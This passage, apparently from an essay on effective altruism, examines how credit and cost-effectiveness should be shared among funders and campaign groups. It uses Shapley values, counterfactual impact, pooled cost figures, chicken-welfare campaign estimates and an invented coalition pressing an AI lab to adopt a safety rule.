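He was arguing against equal shares, but the Shapley values are also 20 and 25 lives, because the rescuers in each mission are interchangeable. Both mistakes could happen at the invented lab. Suppose the insider and A are in place, B's campaign is certain to work, and C could spend its money on a change worth 5 units at another lab. C's share of the rule is 8.3 units, which is more than 5, so it joins B, adds nothing, and gives up the 5 units. Or suppose A could have won a change worth 60 units elsewhere, as D did. A's share of the rule is 41.7 units, which is less than 60, so it leaves, and the lab never adopts a rule worth 100.

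If the value function includes what each party could have achieved elsewhere, it works for the second mission but makes the first worse. In the second, the rescuer who could save 50 people alone is credited with those 50 lives, plus a quarter of the 50 more that the joint mission saves. That share of 62.5 is more than 50, so the rescuer joins. In the first, the fifth rescuer's share for standing uselessly on the platform rises from 20 lives to 26, because the rescuer now gets credit for the ten lives in every order where fewer than three others have arrived.

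Counterfactual impact also has an apparent counterexample, which the 2026 blog post discusses. Four rescuers can save 100 people together or 50 each by working alone. Each seems to do better by joining, with an impact of 100 instead of 50, yet they would save 200 by working separately. According to the post, this comparison is wrong. If one rescuer's refusal would lead the other three to work alone too, refusing saves 200 people and joining saves 100. Joining is right only if the other three will stick with the joint rescue whatever the fourth does, in which case joining saves 100 people instead of 50. (The post says 200 instead of 100, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Sempere's Alice and Bob, who each backed the worse joint project, made the same mistake if either could have changed the other's mind.

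Redundancy is harder for Parfit to handle. In his Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform when four would be enough. Together they save a hundred lives, but none of them individually makes a difference. Parfit answered that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people, even if it benefits nobody by itself. He then tried to define the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the benefit by all acting differently. This definition fails here because any two of the five could have prevented the rescue, and there is no reason to pick one pair over another. B and C are in a similar position, and Parfit's principle explains why it would be wrong to say that their campaigning achieved nothing.

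The blog post criticizes the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy when his mother chose to use the bed net. A reader objected that Wenar was asking how to assign credit, whereas Parfit was asking how to choose an action. That objection seems right, since nothing in the rescue missions rules out giving each of the four necessary rescuers a quarter of the praise.

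### Three teams and one prize

Manheim's post started an argument about whether shares can guide decisions when several parties are still deciding what to do. He thought effective altruists had become worse at cooperating with everyone else because they counted only what would not have happened without them. His example was the three Western covid vaccines of 2020. Each seems to have had little counterfactual value, because the other two would have been approved anyway.

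He then imagined three teams, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. Those three chances add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. Manheim worried that nobody would fund any of the teams if a working vaccine were worth only three times what a funder requires to back one. A commenter called tobycrisford replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure only if the other two teams will definitely go ahead. If they are still deciding, each team's chance of being the only one to succeed is higher.

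The same commenter then used the example to argue against Shapley values, with a prize of 8 and a cost of 2 for each team that tries.

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Expected prize | Total cost | Net value | Added by the last team | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |

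One team or two would be best, with a net value of 2. The comment at first put each team's Shapley value above 2. In the discussion that followed, Vasco Grilo corrected this with a general formula for N teams that each pay c for a chance p of winning V:

Shapley value of each team = [1 − (1 − p)^N] × V ÷ N − c

For three teams this gives 7/3 − 2, or 1/3. As tobycrisford pointed out, the correction didn't fix the method, because 1/3 is still positive. If each team goes ahead whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will try, and the third will reduce the net value from 2 to 1.

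Grilo replied that a positive value only means that trying is better than doing nothing. The Shapley value before costs is 7/3 and the cost is 2, so each unit spent returns 7/6. A team that could get a higher return elsewhere should spend its money there.

This is a fair point about real budgets, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each team could get a return of 1.1 elsewhere. Trying for the prize looks better, with a return of 7/6, so all three try and together produce 7 units. They would have produced 8.4 if one had tried and the other two had spent their money elsewhere. If the outside return is 1.5 instead, all three go elsewhere and produce 9 units, but they would have produced 10 if one had tried for the prize. Identical teams have identical shares, so comparing shares with outside returns leads all three to the same choice, when the best plan in both cases is for one to try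 for the prize and two to go elsewhere.

If teams have the same goals, tobycrisford suggested, they can talk, work out how many should try, and decide who steps back. Two campaigns aimed at the same lab could do this with a phone call. Manheim answered that it isn't always so easy, because each team controls only its own decision and the others may want different things.

The philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed a way to combine the two methods in a comment on Sempere's original essay. He thought that the Shapley value works well when everyone is deciding together, but that counterfactual impact is better once the others have committed themselves. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards project P, and Alice can either complete it and create 15 units of value or fund something else and create 10. Her Shapley value for P is only 7.5, so if she simply chose the option with the higher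 Shapley value, she would fund the other project and create less value. Ord suggested treating any decision that is no longer "live" as part of the background, and calculating shares only among the parties whose decisions are still live. A decision can stop being live before anyone acts on it. If Alice knows that Bob loves P and will give to it for family reasons, she should count his money as already there.

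Ord's rule gives the right answer in both of Parfit's missions. Once the other rescuers have committed, only one decision is still open, and a lone decision-maker's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. The fifth rescuer in the first mission gets zero for joining and ten for leaving. The fourth in the second mission gets a hundred for joining and fifty for leaving. Grilo concluded that Shapley values don't mislead anyone who correctly counts the parties still deciding. tobycrisford replied that the same could be said of counterfactual impact, as long as people correctly judge how likely the others are to contribute, and Grilo agreed two years later.

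An organization planning a campaign may struggle to know whether another party's decision could still change. Manheim argued that large funders should almost never assume that it is fixed, because other funders watch what they do and adjust next year's budgets. If one organization always stays out when another has committed, the other may learn to hold back. So C might reasonably join B once, at a small cost, to keep B willing to campaign in future. C's reason would be its effect on B's later decisions, which is itself a counterfactual impact, and not the 8.3 units of credit.

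Another commenter, MichaelStJules, asked what anyone would maximize. A group that maximizes its own Shapley value may do completely redundant work to get credit. If everyone instead tries to maximize the sum of the shares, they are trying to maximize the value of the whole result, which doesn't require calculating the shares. Manheim conceded the next day that Shapley values were the wrong tool. He still thought it was no help to tell people to estimate counterfactuals better, because that amounts to telling them to get the right answer.

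### Rewarding the more valuable route

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves an impossibility theorem that bears directly on whether some other credit rule could always lead a group seeking credit to choose the most valuable plan. Sempere outlined an early impossibility theorem about attributing value in *Shapley values II* (2020), comparing it to Kenneth Arrow's result about voting.

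They consider a creator who can reach the same kind of result by several routes. A software engineer, for instance, can build a feature on somebody else's library or write everything from scratch. Each route has its own value function. The creator picks a route, and the credit rule then divides the value of that route into shares, none of them negative. The paper asks whether the rule can satisfy four conditions:

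- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the chosen route.
- Nullity: someone who would add nothing on any route gets nothing.
- Submodularity: overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when the rule considers them together.
- Incentive compatibility: if the creator could add something on at least one route, the routes that give her the most credit are all among the most valuable.

Submodularity is a condition on how credit compares across value functions. Given two value functions, v and w, a third takes the larger of their values for every group and route, and a fourth takes the smaller. Each person's total credit under the third and fourth must be no more than their total under v and w. Shapley's additivity axiom is a special case in which the two totals are equal, so the theorem covers the Shapley value. It also covers the rule that credits each party with whatever it added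 in the order in which people actually joined.

With two or more routes, no credit rule can meet all four conditions. Half of the proof shows that under efficiency and submodularity, credit can't depend on the routes the creator didn't choose. It splits the value function into one part for the chosen route and another for everything else. The second part is worth nothing on the chosen route, so efficiency gives everyone zero credit for it. Submodularity then implies that nobody gets more credit from the full function than from the first part alone. Both sets of credit add up to the value of the chosen route, so nobody can get less either, and the two sets must be identical.

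The other half of the proof needs only two routes. On the first, the creator can produce a small value, δ, without help. The second is worth 1, but somebody else produces all of it. If she takes the first, she gets all of δ because nobody else has added anything. If she takes the second, a rule that ignores the unused route gives her zero because she has added nothing. She therefore takes the first, however small δ is.

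Suppose another lab asks group A to recommend one of two rules. The weak rule is worth 10 units to the world, and A could get it adopted without help. The strong rule is worth 100 units, and group E, which wrote it, would do all the work of getting it adopted if A recommended it. A would get 10 units of credit for the weak rule and none for the strong one, so if A cares only about credit, it recommends the weak rule and the world loses 90 units.

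A sensible evaluator would object that A's recommendation was a contribution. Listing it as necessary gives A and E 50 units each, and A now prefers the strong rule. But a milder form of the problem remains wherever a valuable rule needs many parties. A's share of the original rule was 41.7 units, so it would get more credit from a rule worth 42 that it could claim alone. Once management is on the list, A's share is 30, and A would prefer a rule worth only 31 that it could claim alone. A credit-seeking group will therefore settle for a weaker policy as the list of necessary partners grows.

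The evaluator can reduce this temptation by including the weaker rule in the value function. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that their theorem does not forbid using counterfactuals to define that function. If A alone could have won a weaker rule worth 50 units, its share of the stronger rule rises from 41.7 to 70.8, and it prefers the stronger rule. But in the case with group E, the same correction gives A only 5 units for the strong rule and 10 for the weak one if the evaluator doesn't count the recommendation.

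The theorem shows that any rule of this kind will fail for some pair of routes, but not how often a nonprofit will face such a pair. It also assumes that the creator wants only credit. Most people who work on AI safety presumably care whether the policy is good, and a group like A might happily recommend E's draft. The risk grows if A's next grant depends on its share of the last success.

Doron-Arad and Mossel also describe a credit rule that always rewards the most valuable route but is not submodular. It divides the result equally among everyone who could have contributed on any route, whether or not the creator took that route. A would get half the value of whichever rule it recommended, 5 units for the weak one or 50 for the strong one, so it would choose the strong one. They liken this to the way scientists cite relevant earlier work without putting a number on each citation. Other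 credit rules also work, and the paper's conditions give no reason to prefer equal shares to some of them. If A chose the weak rule anyway, E would get 5 units for a policy it had no part in, and every group with an unused draft would have a reason to ask for the same.

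## How double counting changes cost-effectiveness rankings

Funders usually divide each group's credit by its spending to find which did the most good per dollar. In the invented example, A spent $2m on the rule, B spent $1m and C spent $0.5m, while D spent $2m to win its separate change worth 60 units. The table shows units of credit per $1m under three ways of counting.

| | A | B | C | D | First choice |
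| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full claims | 50 | 100 | 200 | 30 | C |
| Counterfactual impact | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 | A |
| Shapley value | 20.8 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 30 | D |

The facts are the same in every row, but a different group ranks first in each. D's figure stays the same because nobody else worked on its change. D rises from last to second to first only because the evaluator counts the other groups' result differently.

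### Why small partners look cheap

A group that claims full credit for the rule divides all 100 units by its own spending and leaves out what its partners spent. C spent a seventh of the $3.5m that went into the rule, so its claim makes the work look seven times as cost-effective as the joint effort was. D had no partners whose spending it could leave out. If four separate groups had split D's work and spent $0.5m each, each could have claimed full credit and reported 120 units per $1m instead of 30, although the change and the total spending would have been the same.

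A funder who ranks by full claims will therefore favour small grants to campaigns that many others have joined, which makes those campaigns even more crowded. Picking the highest figure adds to the error. Saulius Šimčikas (2019), in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, explains the "optimizer's curse" with the example of ten identical items weighed on very inaccurate scales. The item that seems heaviest is the one whose weight the scales overestimated most. Full claims exaggerate cost-effectiveness most for the smallest partner in the most expensive coalition, so that partner is likely to rank first.

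### Pooling the costs

The pooled figure avoids the problem by counting the result once and each dollar once, so nobody has to agree on how to divide the credit first. A, B and C together produced 100 units for $3.5m, or 28.6 units per $1m, slightly less than D's 30.

At 28.6 units per $1m, the joint effort as the groups ran it was a slightly worse use of money than D's work. But A and C without B would have produced the same 100 units for $2.5m, or 40 per $1m, which is well above D. The pooled figure is lower because it includes B's $1m, which turned out to add nothing. A funder who saw only that figure might abandon the whole coalition for D when the better choice was to drop B.

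The pooled figure also depends on whose costs the evaluator includes. The insider received no grant, but if the hours spent arguing for the rule were worth $0.5m, the figure falls to 25. Šimčikas imagines volunteers running a campaign whose only budget is for snacks. Their impact per dollar would look enormous, but doubling the snack budget wouldn't double their impact.

The lab's costs could be much larger. If it spends $5m on staff and testing to comply with the rule, including that money lowers the pooled figure to 11.8 units per $1m. Šimčikas describes the same uncertainty about whether to count a government's spending when it distributes a vaccine that a charity bought. A donor who wants to know what philanthropic money achieved can leave out the lab's $5m. Someone who asks whether the rule was worth having should consider what the lab would otherwise have done with the money. If the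 lab took it from safety research that would have produced 40 units, the rule's net value is 60 units and the pooled figure is 17.1, with the $5m left out of the costs. If the money would have gone to shareholders, a safety funder may see little loss. The evaluator has to treat D the same way, since D's change may also have cost a lab money.

The total should also include money spent on failed attempts. The charity Nothing But Nets once told donors that $100 had saved ten lives, because a bed net cost about $10. But most nets don't save a life, and when Šimčikas wrote, GiveWell estimated that saving a life through a similar charity cost roughly $3,500. If A, B and C had first spent $1.5m trying to get another lab to adopt the rule and failed, their pooled figure would be 20.

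In a comment on Šimčikas's list, abrahamrowe showed how ranking charities separately can spoil a joint campaign. Two charities, here called X and Y, want promises from a company that uses 10 million chickens a year and another that uses 1 million. X can win over the large company for $1,000 or the small one for $1,500, while Y would need $1,500 for the large company or $1,000 for the small one. If they work together on both companies, each pays half of what it would have paid to win both alone, and an evaluator splits the credit equally. The table corrects a small error in Y's last figure and adds the pooled column.

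| Plan | X, chickens per dollar | Y, chickens per dollar | Total cost | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X takes the large company, Y the small one | 10,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 | 5,500 |
| Both work on both companies | 4,400 | 4,400 | $2,500 | 4,400 |
| Y takes the large company, X the small one | 667 | 6,667 | $3,000 | 3,667 |

All three plans help the same 11 million chickens, so the cheapest is best, and it also has the highest pooled figure. But the cheapest plan gives Y its worst rating, and if Y's donations depend on that rating, Y has a reason to push for one of the others.

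### The chicken-welfare estimate

The best-known pooled estimate of this kind comes from the real campaigns behind that example, in which animal charities press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens and to improve conditions for broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Šimčikas's *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (2019) covers every charity's campaigns in every country from 2005 to the end of 2018. The range in the title is his subjective 90 per cent confidence interval.

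For hens, he began with the number the companies used and subtracted those that would have been cage-free anyway, which left 240 to 390 million at any one time. He multiplied this by the share of promises he expected companies to keep (48 to 84 per cent) and by the number of years a promise would make a difference (4 to 36). Then he divided by the $36m to $84m he thought charities had spent on the cage-free campaigns. His average of 15 years, with rough midpoints for the other figures, gives a little over 50 years of hen life per dollar.

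His reasons for pooling apply just as well to AI labs. One charity might film conditions on farms, another work out what to demand, a third win a company's promise and a fourth check that the company keeps it. Success might need all of them. Fifty-nine organizations campaigned before the hotel company Marriott made a global promise in 2018. Timing also matters, because many companies gave in during 2016 and an estimate for that year alone would have left out much of the earlier work that led them to do so.

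Even this estimate excludes the roughly $25.7m that supporters spent on three ballot measures in California and Massachusetts, which may have made companies more willing to make promises. It also excludes the future cost of making companies keep those promises, which Compassion in World Farming, one of the charities, put at half of an organization's total cost. If enforcement cost as much as all the campaigning up to 2018, the cost-effectiveness would halve. Šimčikas still got 1.25 hen-years per dollar with very pessimistic assumptions and $200m for enforcement.

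He has not published a full revision. He later described a more detailed estimate of 65 chicken-years per dollar for corporate and legislative reforms in 2019 and 2020, and said the figure for 2016 to 2018 was about 2.5 times higher, or around 160. He could not make the detailed estimate public, so outsiders cannot check these figures. He also came to think that his 2019 estimate was too low, partly because he had underestimated how long the promises would matter.

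Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* notes that estimates vary widely and takes the bottom of Šimčikas's range, nine hen-years per dollar, as a likely minimum. The Humane League, one of the campaigning charities, quotes his range as 12 to 160. Its published estimate for its own cage-free work from 2015 to 2024 is much lower, about two hens per dollar, but that figure counts each hen once, without multiplying by years. Multiplying it by Šimčikas's average of 15 years would give about 30 hen-years per dollar, well inside his range.

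The Humane League also reduces its total by a "credit multiplier" to account for other groups' work, so its figure is a credit share rather than a pooled one. It chose not to release the underlying data because early readers had drawn wrong conclusions from individual years, so outsiders can't check whether its share and the other groups' shares of the same promise add up to one. The pooled estimate doesn't have this problem, though it has other uncertainties.

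### Claims stacked in layers

B and C's claims overlap because they worked side by side, but claims can also overlap along a chain of payments. Suppose a donor gave $2m to a regranting fund, which collects donations and chooses where to send them, and the fund passed the money to A. The donor, the fund and A each record the rule's 100 units. As with Savoie's four groups, each claim may be right on its own.

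A chain like this is easy to miss because it doesn't change the cost-effectiveness ratio. The donor, the fund and A all divide 100 units by the same $2m and get 50 per $1m. Anyone who adds up the three reports gets 300 units for $6m, which is also 50 per $1m, even though both totals are three times too large.

The ratio does go wrong if one party divides by only its own, smaller budget. Suppose the fund spent $0.1m of its own money on the staff who chose the grant. Dividing the 100 units by that amount lets it report 1,000 units per $1m. A fairer claim would depend on what the donor would have done without the fund. If the donor would have given the $2m to D for another change worth 60 units, the fund improved the outcome by 40 units, or 400 per $1m of its own spending. That is an excellent return on its staff's time, but a new donor can't buy more rules at that price, because each rule also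 needs a $2m grant.

The simplest remedy is to record results and spending at one layer, usually the organization that did the work, and to list the donor and the fund as sources of its money. The only new cost is the fund's $0.1m, which lowers the pooled figure for the rule from 28.6 to 27.8. If the evaluator also wants credit shares for the donor and the fund, it should group them with A in one union. The three then split A's 41.7 units equally, getting 13.9 each. Otherwise, their combined share would grow just because the money had passed through more intermediaries.

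### When one funder's money moves another's

Funders also affect one another. Suppose P and Q each give A $1m, and A needs the full $2m to draft the rule. Everyone else's part is in place. Q has another $1m, which produces 30 units at D's rate of return. The total is 130 units, and P's impact depends on what Q would have done if P had not given.

| Without P's grant, Q would have | Total without P | P's impact |
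| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid A the whole $2m | 100 | 30 |
| Spent its whole $2m at D's rate | 60 | 70 |
| Given A $1m anyway, too little for the draft | 30 | 100 |

In the first row, P's money displaced Q's. According to the grant agreement, P paid for A's draft, but P changed only Q's other work. In the second, P attracted $1m from Q, which has an opportunity cost because that money would have produced 30 units elsewhere. P can claim the whole rule only in the third row, where Q's $1m would have been useless without P's. If Q was equally necessary there, an equal division would give each funder 50 units. If P rules out the third row and thinks the first two are equally likely, its expected impact is 50 units.

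Attracting money can even do harm. If Q's $1m would have produced more than 100 units elsewhere, the world would have been better off without P's grant.

MichaelStJules, in another comment on Šimčikas's list, warned that estimates may treat lost opportunities as costs in one place and as reductions in impact in another. In the second row, subtracting the lost 30 units gives P 70 units per $1m. Adding Q's $1m to the costs instead gives 100 units for $2m, or 50 per $1m. Either method can be reasonable, but a ranking that uses the first for A and the second for its rival will unfairly favour A.

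Funders disagree about how often one donation leads to another. Šimčikas was suspicious of donation matching because the matching donor would often have given anyway. abrahamrowe, who had raised funds for about five nonprofits, replied that all but about two of more than 20 matching campaigns had been true matches. An evaluator needs to know both whether an offer was conditional and where the money would have gone otherwise. A fundraiser is in a good position to know the first but is less likely to know the second.

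Restricting a grant to one project doesn't guarantee that the project gets more money. If A had already set aside $2m of its general funds for the draft, and P then gave $1m for the draft alone, A could move $1m of its own money to other work. If it did, P should judge the grant by that other work.

### The next dollar

All these figures describe money already spent. A funder deciding on a new grant needs marginal cost-effectiveness. Suppose a second lab offers the same opportunity, with a sympathetic insider, and A already has its $2m. The value of a campaign grant then depends on which campaigns already have funding.

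| Campaign already funded | New grant | Units added | Units per $1m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | B | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | C | 100 | 200 |
| Neither | B and C together | 100 | 66.7 |

Another dollar for B adds nothing if C is funded, and vice versa. Each estimate of zero is correct only while the other campaign continues, so a funder who cut both because of these estimates would lose the whole rule and waste A's $2m.

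C's 200 units per $1m equals its full claim, which looked like the most inflated figure in the first table. The figure is right for a funder who has already paid A, has no other campaign and can hire C for $0.5m, but wrong for one comparing C's past work with D's, because it leaves out the $2m that made C's success possible.

Past averages can mislead even when no group is redundant. Šimčikas warned that his estimate did not show what another dollar would achieve. Charities had already paid to set themselves up and learn how to campaign, which should make later campaigns cheaper. But they had probably picked the easiest companies first, and few demands were as simple as getting hens out of cages. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought its marginal opportunities in farm animal welfare were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in his estimate. In *Cost-effectiveness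 of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, Vasco Grilo applied that fraction to the averages of 54 chicken-years per dollar for cage-free campaigns and 15 for broiler campaigns, which gave marginal estimates of 10.8 and 3.

The fifth is one funder's judgement, but some adjustment of this kind is needed for AI labs too, because a coalition that has won over the most cooperative lab has to approach a less cooperative one next.

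### Benefits that arrive in lumps

Multiplying the average benefit per dollar by a single fraction for shared credit can't correct that average if the benefits come all at once. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticizes charity evaluators for "myopic marginalism", which means assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as previous ones. This assumption works for bed nets, since each additional net does roughly as much good as the one before, but it fails when an effort achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size.

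In one thought experiment, a farmer named Mnemosyne wants to clear a lump of hardened magma from her field. She can't lift it alone, but she can with her wife, Scathach. The first worker adds nothing and the second gets the lump lifted, though both work equally well. If Mnemosyne assumed the next worker would add as little as the first, she would never hire anyone to clear the rest of the field.

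Their real examples are oppressive customs, which people follow because everyone around them does. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first families to stop may have been worse off for it, while the family that brought the minority to that size produced most of the benefit. A charity working against such a custom will therefore look useless until just before it succeeds.

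Lab policies often work like this too, since a campaign may achieve nothing until the lab gives in. Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could solve the problem in principle, but that evaluators almost never know where the tipping point is. Mnemosyne doesn't need credit shares to decide whom to hire, though, because she only has to know that two workers can lift a lump.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators can't reliably rank charities with lumpy benefits against charities such as bed net distributors, so donors may reasonably choose either. They accept that a donor may prefer the charity with better evidence, but deny that rationality requires it.

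Someone who maximizes expected value could reply that a funder doesn't need to know the tipping point, only how likely each possible tipping point is. Suppose the insider and A are ready, and there is a 50 per cent chance that no campaign would move the lab. If one would, the spending required is equally likely to be any amount up to $2m. The first $0.1m then has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning the rule, so it is worth 2.5 units, or 25 units per $1m. The chance of winning the rule grows smoothly with spending, even though the benefit still comes all at once.

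For the same reason, a record of failure can mislead. After $1.5m without success, the average return is zero. But the funder has now ruled out three-quarters of the possible tipping points, so the next $0.1m has a 4 per cent chance of success, or 40 units per $1m. The campaign is now a better investment than it was at the start, even though the chance that the lab will never give in has risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

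At 25 units per $1m, the first grant looks worse than D's work at 30. However, a funder who plans to continue until the lab gives in or spending reaches $2m has a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 units and expects to spend $1.5m. The whole campaign therefore yields an expected 33.3 units per $1m, which is better than D's work. Even when using probabilities, the funder has to judge the whole plan and not just the first grant.

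Šimčikas suggested a similar approach for hens. Once most of a region's hens are out of cages, producers may stop building cages, so the last few promises could help hens whose owners promised nothing. He thought a better model might estimate the probability that each region would go completely cage-free and multiply it by the number of hens there.

The reply depends on having good probability estimates. In the invented campaign, the plan beats D if the chance that the lab can be moved at all is above about 46 per cent. If every plausible estimate is between 60 and 80 per cent, the funder can choose the campaign without knowing the tipping point. If the estimates run from 20 to 80 per cent, a funder who takes the midpoint will choose the campaign, but a slightly lower estimate would reverse the decision. The second situation is probably common because there are only a handful of frontier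 labs to learn from, and Côté and Steuwer seem right that neither choice is a mistake in that situation.

### Choosing a figure for the decision

When deciding whether to renew a single grant, the funder should estimate its counterfactual impact from now on, given what others are likely to do. Suppose that A and the insider will do their part and that either B's or C's campaign would succeed. Renewing B's grant for $1m is then worth nothing if C is certain to campaign. If there is a 25 per cent chance that C will close, the renewal is worth 25 units, less than the 30 units that $1m would produce at D's rate. Renewal becomes the better choice once that chance is above 30 per cent.

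An average can hide how uncertain such a decision is. In the earlier case, where A's impact might have been 100, 40 or zero, the average was 62, or 31 units per $1m. That put A just ahead of D, but there was only a 50 per cent chance that A had done better. Derek Foster, who reviewed Šimčikas's list, recommended reporting the probability that a project meets a given standard of cost-effectiveness, because a single ratio doesn't show it.

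A funder choosing a portfolio should compare whole sets of grants. Suppose the opportunities in the example all come up again, nobody else will pay for them, and the funder has $2.5m. The next table shows what happens if it funds groups in the order of each ranking, skipping any that it can't afford or that score zero.

| Basis for choosing | Groups funded | Units produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full claims | C and B | 0 |
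| Counterfactual impact | A | 0 |
| Shapley value | D and C | 60 |
| Value of each possible set | A and C | 100 |

A funder following the first ranking would pay for two campaigns and no draft, while one following the second would pay for a draft and no campaign. The Shapley ranking leads to a better result only because D can succeed alone, and the $0.5m spent on C is wasted. The best set is A and C, although no ranking puts those two at the top. With $4.5m, the funder could add D and get 160 units. David Manheim made a related point about Šimčikas's list, that evaluators who analyse projects separately undervalue diversification because they can't see how the projects' risks combine. B may be worth including as insurance, but an evaluator would have to look at the whole set to tell.

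Pooled figures are the best starting point for comparing causes, because they don't depend on how many organizations divided up the work. The figures must have the same scope, so a funder comparing lab policy with chicken welfare shouldn't set one famous victory at a lab against all the campaigning that Šimčikas counted. The four invented groups produced 160 units for $5.5m, or 29.1 per $1m. If other groups spent $2.5m on lab campaigns that won nothing, the figure for the whole cause falls to 20 per $1m. The funder then has to adjust both causes' figures to estimate what an additional dollar would achieve, and decide how many years of better life for a hen are worth as much as one unit of safety.

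## Setting rules for claims and for paying on them

A grantmaker who funds several groups working on the same labs should settle how the groups will report shared results before there are any, because afterwards each group will know which rule favours it. Aid agencies and charities have had this problem for years, and several have written down how they handle it.

### Rules already in use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects figures on how much private money public lenders bring into poorer countries. When several public lenders back the same loan, each would like to claim credit for all the private money. The OECD's *Handbook on measuring and reporting on Mobilised Private Finance* (2025) credits half of it to the public institution that arranged the loan and divides the other half among all the public lenders, including the arranger, in proportion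 to what each lent.

In the handbook's example, the arranger lends $10m, a second public lender adds $5m, and a private lender adds $7m. The arranger reports $3.5m plus two-thirds of the remaining $3.5m, for a total of $5.83m. The second lender reports $1.17m. These add up to the private lender's $7m, so nobody can count it twice. A lender also gains nothing by splitting in two, as group A did under the Shapley value, because its halves would together lend the same amount.

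The rule doesn't prevent false claims of causation. The OECD assumes the private lender would not have lent without the public ones, and if that is wrong, the two public lenders still report $7m. The reported amounts also depend heavily on who arranges the loan. In a second version of the example, a private company arranges the loan and lends the $10m itself. The remaining public lender still lends only $5m but now reports $17m, more than 14 times as much as before.

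Development banks instead credit all the private money to whichever institution led the deal. OECD member countries objected to crediting only the arranger in 2014 (OECD, 2015), and a joint comparison of the two methods in 2019 ended without agreement. Either method gives the right total for the loan in the example if both lenders use it. If the arranger followed the banks' method and the second lender followed the OECD's, they would report an incorrect total of $8.17m.

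The Global Fund, which pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, doesn't divide results. Since 2017 it has counted every life saved by the national programs in the countries where it invests. Its current *Results Methodology* says that partners in the same program "ought to cite the same results". It describes an HIV program in which the Fund buys the medicines, the American program PEPFAR pays for clinics and laboratory tests, and the government runs the supply chain. Patients need all three, and the Fund thinks dividing the credit among them would be arbitrary.

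The Global Fund's *2026 Results Report* (2026) credits the programs it supports with saving 72 million lives since 2002. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) reports that PEPFAR is credited with saving 26 million. Adding the two figures would give 98 million but double-count the patients whom both had helped to treat.

The Global Fund's *Measuring and Reporting Results* (2019) defends the policy on the practical grounds that celebrating individual projects would tempt partners to pick out the successful ones and would undermine collaboration. The policy also stops a funder from announcing success in a country where the epidemic is getting worse. But a donor can learn very little from it about what the Fund's own money achieved. The 72 million comes from comparing the actual world with one that lacked the main treatments and programs, not one that lacked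 the Global Fund, and the size of the Fund's grant to a country doesn't affect that country's total. The Fund tracks its grants separately, by whether each one meets its targets and spends its money.

*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) describes one rule for GiveWell and another for partners. If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Giving What We Can counts the whole donation. It chooses "usefulness over 'correct' attribution" so that it has a reason to work with that donor for the full amount. If GiveWell was the main influence and Giving What We Can changed nothing, Giving What We Can counts nothing. This rule excludes claims from organizations that made no difference, but it lets two necessary organizations report the same dollars. GiveWell (2025) checks its records against other organizations' data to avoid counting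 any funds twice, which is one reason its annual figures take at least six months. These checks protect GiveWell's own total, but anyone who adds that total to Giving What We Can's could still count the same donation twice.

Giving What We Can does divide the credit with partners that recruit people to its 10% Pledge. It estimates that an average pledge causes $15,000 in donations to highly effective charities. Organizations had been crediting the full amount to winning the pledge, which left nothing for keeping the pledger giving. The 2025 guidance assigns $10,000 to winning the pledge and $5,000 to Giving What We Can for the later work. Whitfield calls these figures subjective and says the priority was to set the right incentives while keeping the figures easy to use.

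The loosest of these rules comes from 80,000 Hours, which remarked in 2018 that it rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of an outcome. The remark informally described the charity's estimates, and the person who made it later explained that the figure meant counterfactual impact, not a share of credit. If every organization adopted 30 per cent as a ceiling, three could together claim at most 90 per cent of a result, but four could claim 120 per cent. An organization whose work was necessary for the result would also have to understate its impact.

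The next table applies each rule to the invented lab. A counts as the leader because it drafted the safety rule. All figures are in units.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | 78.6 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 100 |
| Development banks | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Global Fund | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300, if anyone adds them |
| Giving What We Can, for donors shared with GiveWell | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
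| 30 per cent as a ceiling | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The insider gets nothing under the first two rules, which follow money and formal roles. Under the fourth, the insider could claim another 100.

### The case against dividing at all

One critic of charity rankings argues that no division of credit is valid when every factor was necessary. The critic borrows from the philosopher John Mackie, who observed that what people call a cause is usually one part of a cluster. A short circuit burns down a house only if there is also oxygen and something flammable nearby. Together these are enough to start the fire, although an arsonist could have started it another way. If any part of the cluster were missing, the rest would not start a fire, so it makes no sense to ask what fraction of the fire the short circuit produced. The insider, A and B form one such cluster, and the insider, A and C form another.

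The critic also shows how funders who reward shares of credit can encourage waste. If credit is divided by spending, a charity that negotiates a discount on bed nets gets a smaller share. A rule that gives more credit for providing more of the necessary parts also encourages waste. Under that rule, a deworming charity that hands out pills in existing schools could increase its share by building new schools next door and attracting the pupils, without deworming any more children.

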